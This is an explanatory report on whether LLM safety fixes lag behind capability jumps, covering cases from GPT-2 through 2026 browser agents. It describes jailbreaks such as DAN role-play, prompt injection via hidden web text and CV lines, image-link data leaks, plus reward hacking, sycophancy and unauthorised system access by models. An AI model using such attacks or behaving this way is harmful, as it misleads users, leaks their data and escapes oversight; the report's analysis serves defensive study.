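# Safety Fixes After Capability Jumps in Large Language Models: Is There a Systematic Lag?

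## What would count as safety lagging behind capability?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to write, translate, answer questions and produce code. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google release new ones every few months. A new model often makes a capability jump, meaning that it can do something its predecessors could not do reliably, such as browse the web, run a program or find a flaw in someone else's software. Many jumps have also brought unwanted behaviour, and developers have responded with safety fixes. A safety fix is any change that reduces a harmful or unintended behaviour, from rewording an instruction to withdrawing the model.

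The claim that safety lags behind capability can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to another. The size of any lag also depends on the starting date chosen and on which repair counts as the fix.

### Where a developer can change a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, developers give the model broad knowledge by running enormous amounts of text through it for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how it behaves towards users and tasks. At OpenAI, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff train the model on good answers written by people or other models, then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers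 more likely. The score combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, for instance by putting the request in Morse code. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Reward hacking, which needs no attacker, means scoring well on a task by a route the designers did not intend, as when a model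 that should make a program pass its tests edits the tests.

The system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, is the quickest thing to change. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and reworded the system prompt that night. Rewording the prompt steers the model but doesn't change what it has learned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. Training had given several models a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and when staff noticed it in GPT-5.5 inside the company's coding tool, they added an instruction against it. The model still had the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin mentions back.

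A rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model, which took around 24 hours for GPT-4o. It discards the good parts of an update along with the bad, and it only helps if the earlier version lacked the fault. If the new ability itself causes the problem, a rollback removes that ability too.

Developers can also add classifiers, smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. This doesn't change the main model, so developers don't have to wait for a new one. Classifiers use extra computing power, and each may cover only one kind of request. They can also miss exchanges in a language or code that they handle worse than the main model does.

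Access limits restrict who can use an ability, and they can take effect at once if the model runs on the company's own computers. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI was keeping its most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This limit reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but it doesn't prevent the model from making mistakes when trusted testers use it. Withdrawal goes further by removing a feature or a whole model, including the useful parts.

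To change the habit itself, a developer has to train the model further. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, which suggests one update every two or three months. New post-training can also introduce faults, as it did when one of those updates caused the flattery. A correction can come too late for the next model. OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Faults in the pre-training data take even longer to repair. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that bad data filtering may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

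All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or patch copies already downloaded, and users can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the filters.

### The dates of an episode

Five dates define an episode: when the capability first existed inside the company, when the public got access to it, when someone first reported a failure, when the first fix arrived, and when a durable fix arrived. A fix is durable if the same kind of failure stays rare in later models and under new attacks. Exposure time is the time from when the capability comes into use to the first fix for a failure it introduced.

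In an invented example, a company builds a model that can read and answer email, and its staff start using it on 1 March. The company releases it to the public on 1 June. On 15 June a researcher reports that a hidden sentence in an incoming message can make the model forward private mail. The company adds a filter on 25 June, but attackers find ways round it throughout the summer. A redesign on 1 December keeps the failure rare.

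| Counting from | To the first fix (25 June) | To the durable fix (1 December) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use (1 March) | 116 days | 275 days |
| Public release (1 June) | 24 days | 183 days |
| First report (15 June) | 10 days | 169 days |

The same facts therefore give a lag of 10 days or 275 days, depending on how it is measured. The company could truthfully advertise the 10 days, which is how long it takes to react once somebody complains. The public is exposed for 24 days. The 116-day figure also covers the exposure of staff and of anything the model could reach from inside the company.

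Suppose instead that the company's own testers find the problem in April and the company adds the filter on 12 May. The exposure time is then minus 20 days counted from public release, because the fix came first, but still plus 72 days counted from internal use. Something like this happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability, which calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model two days later with strengthened protections. Counted from public release, that is a negative lag. It shows that a safeguard came first, but not how well the safeguard works.

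Real dates are messier than the invented ones. Internal and public dates can be months apart. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because it was too good at finding software bugs, then released a version to the public several months later. Some models never get a public date. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The first report can also come long after the first failure. KBC describes how OpenAI's models got into Australian government systems without authorisation in June 2026, in incidents that became public only in September.

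Outsiders may not know when a fix was made, because a company can change a filter or a system prompt without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model users get is the one described in the company's safety documents.

We can only judge in hindsight when a problem was durably fixed. In March 2026 OpenAI retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. Mentions dropped, and an observer that month might have concluded that the problem was fixed. But GPT-5.5, which was released without the setting, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

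### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that safety lags may mean only that fixes come after failures. To support this, one would list capability jumps without looking at what went wrong afterwards, and then find that most of them led to a failure in public use before any fix. A good number of jumps whose safeguards were ready at release, and held, would count against it. If the list is instead built from famous failures, the repairs will always come second, because every case was chosen for having already failed. Some of the pattern also comes from the way developers train models to resist attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they need specific examples of an attack to train against, so a few of these fixes could hardly have come earlier.

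A stronger claim is that safeguards are weaker than the current risk requires. The order of events cannot settle this, since a safeguard can be in place on the first day and still be too weak. Judging the claim requires a standard for how much protection is enough, and against whom. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows why this is difficult. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tried, but the effort required varied. In two tests six months apart, both on requests about biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than 7 hours to break the other. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break might stop nearly every amateur but hardly delay a well-funded laboratory. The institute adds that a model's compliance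 may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or of no use to a novice.

A measured risk above a level fixed in advance, even with safeguards running, would be evidence that safety lags behind capability. A well-supported case that the remaining risk is below that level would refute the claim. The closest existing equivalents to such levels are capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The developer usually both sets the threshold and judges whether its own safeguards suffice, so a favorable judgment is weaker evidence than it looks. The claim is better supported for ordinary mistakes, such as invented facts and faulty code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

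The remaining claim is that safeguards improve more slowly than capabilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's figures, the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. The effort needed to jailbreak a leading system rose about 40-fold between the two tests. This gap doesn't establish that safeguards improved faster. The 40-fold figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended domains, and the weaker one fell to a trick that was already public. The more serious problem is that hours of attack and hours of task are different quantities, and we don't know how many of one offset how many of the other.

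Better data of the same kind would be of limited help. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that safety scores can rise while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. A proper test would need a common unit, such as expected harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) attempts this for one extreme outcome, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its model, danger builds up with each month a capable system exists and each gain in capability, while safety research lowers the danger from all later systems. The paper's central unknown is how much a month of research lowers that danger, which nobody has measured.

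Two results suggest that safety requires separate work and does not simply come with greater capability, which is a weaker claim than one about speed. In results from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between models' capability and their robustness to attack, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), found that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Neither result measures whether safety work is keeping pace with capability. Even if safety were improving faster, safeguards that started far behind could stay inadequate for years.

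### Why a safeguard might be missing

A safeguard may be missing because nobody knows how to build it. This is a lag in method, and prompt injection is the clearest case. David C contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop that attack completely with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, in which the applicant's CV sits alongside the recruiter's instructions. Training a model to favour the instructions and marking which parts are data both help, but David C thinks it very possible that no complete cure will ever exist.

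SQL injection shows a lag in deployment, where people know of an adequate safeguard but have not applied it where it is needed. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of their owners had protected them. The flattering GPT-4o update is close to a deployment lag. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not yet built their work into its pre-launch checks, and no launch test tracked flattery. It is debatable whether that research already amounted to an adequate safeguard.

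Whether a lag is one of method or deployment depends on what counts as an adequate fix. Nobody can make a model immune to hidden instructions, but a company can refuse to give a model that reads strangers' email the power to send money. David C recommends restrictions like this. A company that skips them has a lag in deployment, even though the underlying problem is one of method.

Safety can also lag across developers, when some apply a safeguard and others with similar models do not. The UK AI Security Institute found that, for the same kind of request, basic and widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributed the difference mostly to how much effort each company had spent and which of its models it had chosen to protect. Open-weight models extend this lag. The institute cites estimates that they trailed the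 best closed models by four to eight months, so an ability that one company guards carefully may soon be available without any effective safeguard. Strong protection on the leading models still gives defenders time. The institute calls this an "adaptation buffer", an interval in which defenders know that an ability is coming and most attackers cannot yet use it.

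## How were the failures of the first text generators and chatbots fixed?

### GPT-2: holding a model back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story for a page or more. On familiar subjects about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published one about 8% of that size.

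In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions while it and selected institutions studied the risks. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month and one about half the size in August. Synced (2019) reports that the full model came out on 5 November.

Researchers gathered some evidence about the original fears in the months in between. A Cornell team showed people GPT-2 articles that a person had selected. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, OpenAI reported in August. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered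 that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weak reassurance because people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them.

Many researchers thought the precaution pointless or harmful. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in VentureBeat that it hurt academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from copying the model. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which he argued did little damage because everyone knows that people alter photographs. He concluded that publicity protects better than secrecy, but allowed that a short delay with a fixed end date might be sensible. *OpenAI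 Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

The critics were right that others could copy the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, estimated that anyone could train such a model in a month for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps double that with trial and error. In August two master's students with no experience of language modelling did roughly that. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released the result and put the cost at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. OpenAI had said from the start that some researchers could reproduce its work and that it wanted time for discussion, and it had about six months before this copy was released.

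Judging by the dates, this safeguard came before any failure, though nobody can say whether it prevented one. It also led to no lasting fix because detection methods lagged behind. In November 2019, there was still no reliable way to tell machine-written text from human writing. Staging also works only while the developer keeps control of the unreleased versions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers, and someone leaked the model 12 days later. By 2026, according to Techzine, anyone could run models far more capable than GPT-2 at home without safeguards.

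### GPT-3: toxic text from harmless openings

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish them. OpenAI (2020) opened the model to a limited group of customers on 11 June through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's continuation back. The company cited its worries over GPT-2 and said it could cut off an API customer who misused the model. It also reviewed each application before it went live.

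*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, September 2020) measured how readily GPT-3 and four other models produced abusive text. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and had the models continue the first half. An automatic classifier then scored the continuations, and any score above 0.5 counted as toxic. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. A single toxic continuation was enough to count an opening, so these figures don't mean that half of what GPT-3 wrote was toxic. Such classifiers also overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority.

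The same researchers tried several remedies on GPT-2, but none was reliable. Banning a list of words lowered the share of harmless openings that led to something toxic only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. Another technique, which adjusts the model's internal state as it writes, lowered it to 17%, but it was so slow that the researchers gave it only 10 tries per opening, so it had fewer chances to produce something toxic than the other methods did.

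In OpenAI's first public response, which involved no change to its models, a spokesperson told Fortune (2020) that toxicity was a hard, industry-wide issue and that the company had updated its FAQ to address it. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledged that staff had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than they might have. Part of the lag therefore came from not fully applying known remedies. But even the best remedies of 2020 left a good deal of toxic output, so better filtering would not have closed the gap, and the rest of the lag came from a lack of effective methods.

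### AI Dungeon

The best-documented failure of GPT-3 in public use occurred in AI Dungeon, a game from the Utah startup Latitude in which a player typed an action and a model wrote what happened next. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game launched in December 2019 on GPT-2. Some players soon complained of sexual content they had not asked for, and within months others reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that blocked certain words, but some players found that the model just used euphemisms instead. In July 2020 the game moved to GPT-3, and its writing improved, including its explicit writing. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filter but exempted Latitude.

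In April 2021, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and told Latitude to act at once. Utah Business reports that Latitude switched on a test filter on 26 April and explained it to players the next day. The filter was crude. A mention of an eight-year-old laptop could set it off, and one player told VICE that it stopped her character from hugging her children goodbye. Other players posted examples of text that it should have caught but didn't. Players also protested when Latitude's staff began reading flagged private stories.

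In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude later admitted that it had rushed out AI Dungeon's filter and wrongly banned some players, including some who had not written the offending text. Latitude had further trained the model on stories that included such material. It removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text.

The exposure time from GPT-3's arrival to the April filter was about nine months. GPT-3 probably worsened an existing fault, because the complaints Wired describes are older, though Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates the problems to the move to GPT-3. Counted from the game's launch, the delay was about sixteen months. Either way, this was mostly a lag in deployment, since a filter existed and OpenAI had chosen not to require it here.

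It is hard to name a durable fix. In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and began sending inputs that tripped OpenAI's filter to its own models instead of blocking them. It still banned sexual content involving minors, but it now had to enforce that ban on those inputs itself. The company says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but that doesn't show what gets past them. Some players had already left for NovelAI, a rival that was building on an open model outside OpenAI's control. NovelAI's chat server gained more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement. NovelAI didn't have the April filter, an example of safety fixes lagging from one developer to the next.

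OpenAI had focused its rules and detection systems on a different danger, political disinformation, which it had worried about since GPT-2. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's output to hinder fake articles, but then found in a pilot study that such caps had little effect on violations. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, for purposes that included promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

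### InstructGPT: learning from human preferences

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a retrained GPT-3, the default model in its API. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question on a web page is not always a helpful or truthful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the fix, which became the basis of the chatbots that followed.

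OpenAI began by training GPT-3 to imitate good answers that about 40 contractors had written to a range of requests. The training used about 13,000 prompts.

Writing answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker. So the contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores translate into a predicted chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

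$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made.

In the last stage OpenAI trained the language model on new prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores. The reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and a language model pushed hard enough towards high scores will find its mistakes. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model of the first stage:

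$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the first-stage model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that first model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the extra reward has to be large enough to offset the penalty. In the final version, OpenAI also mixed in some of the original next-word training, because the new training had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.

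Contractors preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT models invented material in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

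So an inexpensive change in training helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size, but the safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and it was no better on tests of social bias. The small model that beat the much larger one was slightly less truthful than an untuned model of its own size on a test of common misconceptions. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and OpenAI left the question of when to refuse for later work.

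InstructGPT became the default more than nineteen months after GPT-3 opened to customers. Other researchers had already used human preferences to train models to summarise, but OpenAI lacked evidence that this would work on everything customers might ask. The fix lagged because the method was still being developed. Early use helped to develop it, since the training prompts came largely from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021, before the final version became the default, and gave the earlier instruction-following models and a free content filter as part of the reason.

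### ChatGPT and the role-play jailbreaks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company applied nearly the same training to conversation, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, and this time tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests. In the launch announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT would still sometimes follow harmful instructions and that the accompanying filter would not catch everything.

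Users were posting ways round the refusals within about two days. ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but would then explain it in a scene for a play. The best-known jailbreak, "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), appeared on the forum Reddit in December and told ChatGPT to play a model with no rules. A version from early February 2023 gave the character points, deducted some for each refusal and threatened it with death if it ran out. These tricks exploited a conflict in the training, which had rewarded the model for following instructions and also for refusing some of them. Role-play requests are instructions too, and ordinary users make thousands of harmless ones.

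OpenAI updated ChatGPT repeatedly over the winter. Users reported that particular prompts had stopped working, and posted new ones. OpenAI did not publish which jailbreaks it had fixed or when, so the failure has a reliable date but the first fix does not. There was also no durable fix. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, who collected such prompts for *Do Anything Now* (2023), found five that worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could block a known wording, but nobody could train a model to recognise every disguise for the same request. Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that developers still could not do this years after this generation of models.

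### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. It mostly worked as a search assistant in short exchanges, but it could turn hostile or strangely intimate in long ones. When one user correctly said that the year was 2023, it told him that he was wrong and had not been a good user. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript on 16 February.

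The day before, Microsoft had said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into answers outside its intended tone, partly because it tended to mirror the tone of the questions. A chatbot also continues from its own earlier replies, so a conversation that has been melodramatic for an hour is likely to stay that way.

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns (a turn being one question and one reply) and each user at 50 turns a day. The exposure time was ten days from public launch, but longer for people who had used earlier test versions. In November 2022 a user had complained on Microsoft's own support forum that a test chatbot called Sydney, a name users later got Bing to reveal, was rude and misbehaving. The cap worked by preventing the long conversations in which the failure occurred, but it also prevented long conversations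 that people had found useful. Microsoft began loosening the cap four days after imposing it, first to six turns, and by early June allowed 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day.

Reports on the scale of February's did not return after Microsoft loosened the limit, which is some evidence of a more durable fix. Microsoft had also made other changes by then. Users could choose a more precise or more creative style, and journalists found that the chatbot now ended conversations when they asked about its feelings. Microsoft published no measurements, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. The lag was in deployment, since a turn limit needs no research. Microsoft could have launched with one, but by its own account it had not fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for entertainment.

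### GPT-4: six months of work before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests, risks and safeguards). It then worked on safety until it released the model on 14 March 2023. It brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk, to attack the model, and used their findings to improve it. It also added a new signal to the training on human preferences. Copies of GPT-4 checked the model's answers against written rules and rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

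On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On the prompts that Gehman and colleagues assembled in 2020, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These rates are not comparable with the worst-of-25 figures for GPT-3, but the improvement, which came two and a half years after the first measurement, is the closest thing in this period to a durable fix for toxic output in ordinary use.

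Users could still get past the new training by disguising their requests, for example as role-play. The system card included examples of jailbreaks that worked on the finished model, and Alex Albert, a student, published another within two days of its release. So OpenAI had a safeguard against direct requests in place before release, but methods for stopping disguised ones still lagged.

Members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on a version of GPT-4 customised for search. People admitted from the preview's waiting list had been talking to it for up to five weeks, so the conversations that led Microsoft to limit turns took place during OpenAI's months of safety work.

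## What happened when models gained tools, longer inputs and custom training?

The first chatbots could only write text for the person using them. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, at first for a small group of testers. The model now read some text written by strangers, and its output could have effects outside the conversation. Over the next two years developers also let models take longer inputs and let customers train their own versions. Each change made possible a kind of failure that existing safeguards did not cover.

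### Text that gives orders

In September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a translation tool built on GPT-3 would stop translating if the text told it to write something else. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem prompt injection that month. It looked like a prank, since people were mostly attacking tools they were using themselves. In February 2023, a month before plugins, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the problem was more serious, because an attacker could target people without contacting them. They hid instructions in a web page, and Bing's chatbot, which could read the page its user had open, followed them and tried to coax personal details out of the user.

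The cause is the lack of separation that David C describes, since the web page and the user's request reach the model in one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can train the model to rank their own text above the user's and the user's above a web page's, as OpenAI researchers described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). But the model only learns to follow this ranking, and nothing in its architecture enforces it.

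A filter can't simply delete everything phrased as a command. "Send the form by Friday" is information if the user wants a summary of her email, but a legitimate instruction if she has asked the program to deal with whatever her accountant needs. Telling the two apart requires judging what she wanted, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement.

### The image-link leak

When a ChatGPT reply contained a picture's web address, the user's browser automatically fetched the picture to display it, which sent the address to whoever ran that website. Hidden instructions could get the model to put part of a private conversation into the address, so an attacker who ran the website would receive it without the user clicking on anything. Roman Samoilenko described the leak in March 2023. Another security researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported it to OpenAI in April and showed in May that a web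 page read through a plugin could trigger it.

OpenAI introduced a partial fix in December, about nine months after plugins first opened to testers, by making ChatGPT check an address before fetching a picture from it. Rehberger found that small amounts of data could still leak and that the iPhone app lacked the check. Microsoft had closed a similar leak in Bing's chatbot by June, about two months after he reported it. The lag was in deployment, since websites had long been able to restrict where their pictures come from, and doing so takes no research on language models.

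The leak came back as OpenAI extended ChatGPT. In September 2024 Rehberger found it in the Mac app, which had no such check. He combined it with ChatGPT's new memory feature, so a single hidden instruction kept leaking later conversations. In August 2025 researchers at the security company Zenity got past the check by using a hosting service it allowed, and extracted data from a Google Drive account connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked these versions after learning of them. Each patch worked, but none was a lasting fix for the whole class of leak.

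### Browser agents

A browser agent clicks, types and buys things on its user's behalf, often inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched one called Comet on 9 July 2025. Later that month Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that hidden text on a page could make Comet give away a login code when the user had only asked for a summary. Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July, which puts the exposure time at 18 days from launch. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. After publishing its findings in August, Brave reported that the problem was still not fully solved.

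Anthropic tested its own agent, Claude for Chrome, against attacks before letting anyone outside the company use it. Without mitigations, 23.6% of 123 test attacks succeeded (Willison, 2025). Mitigations cut the rate to 11.2%, and they were in place when Anthropic opened the agent to 1,000 customers in August 2025. The day after the launch, Willison quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as writing that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". When Anthropic released a wider version in November, it tested both that version and the original against an attacker that tried many known techniques. The new version's rate was lower, at about 1%, which the company still called a meaningful risk.

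OpenAI launched its agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that several researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could redirect it. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company had responded by training a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes a hidden instruction, receives a simulation of how the agent would react, and revises the instruction several times before choosing a final version. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

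OpenAI then retrained the agent against attacks that had worked and sent the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI found this class of attack before seeing anyone use it, so the fix may have come before any harm, though it came two months after launch.

Retraining of this kind works only as well as the collection of attacks it uses. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks they knew to be vulnerable. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller collection in 11.

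That is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the team ran. The team's explanation is that an attack tool that finds one good trick tends to keep rewording it, so the model trains against the same trick thousands of times. The team then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained with this system, but attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

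Researchers continued to demonstrate successful attacks in 2026. In June, Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that the security company LayerX had bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in ten days, including Claude for Chrome, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work. The same limitation applies to *FrontierBreach*, in which PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such attacks, reports successes against leading models from every provider.

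### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish rates, many of them from a test that the security company Gray Swan runs. The test uses about 1,800 attacks that people devised in public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 both include results from it. VentureBeat reported figures for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

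| Published | System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 attacks, no mitigations | 23.6% | Willison |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | One try | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | Up to 200 tries | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, up to 15 tries | 8.5% | OpenAI |
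| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, up to 15 tries | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, writing code | Trained attacker, share of all tries | 56.87%, or 12.80% with safeguards | Anthropic |

The number of tries matters a great deal. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

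With $p$ at 17.8%, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. The reported figure is 78.6%, which suggests that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Even a low success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises any of them.

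Attack success rates also depend on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 tries on Gray Swan's test. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model on a version of Gray Swan's test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

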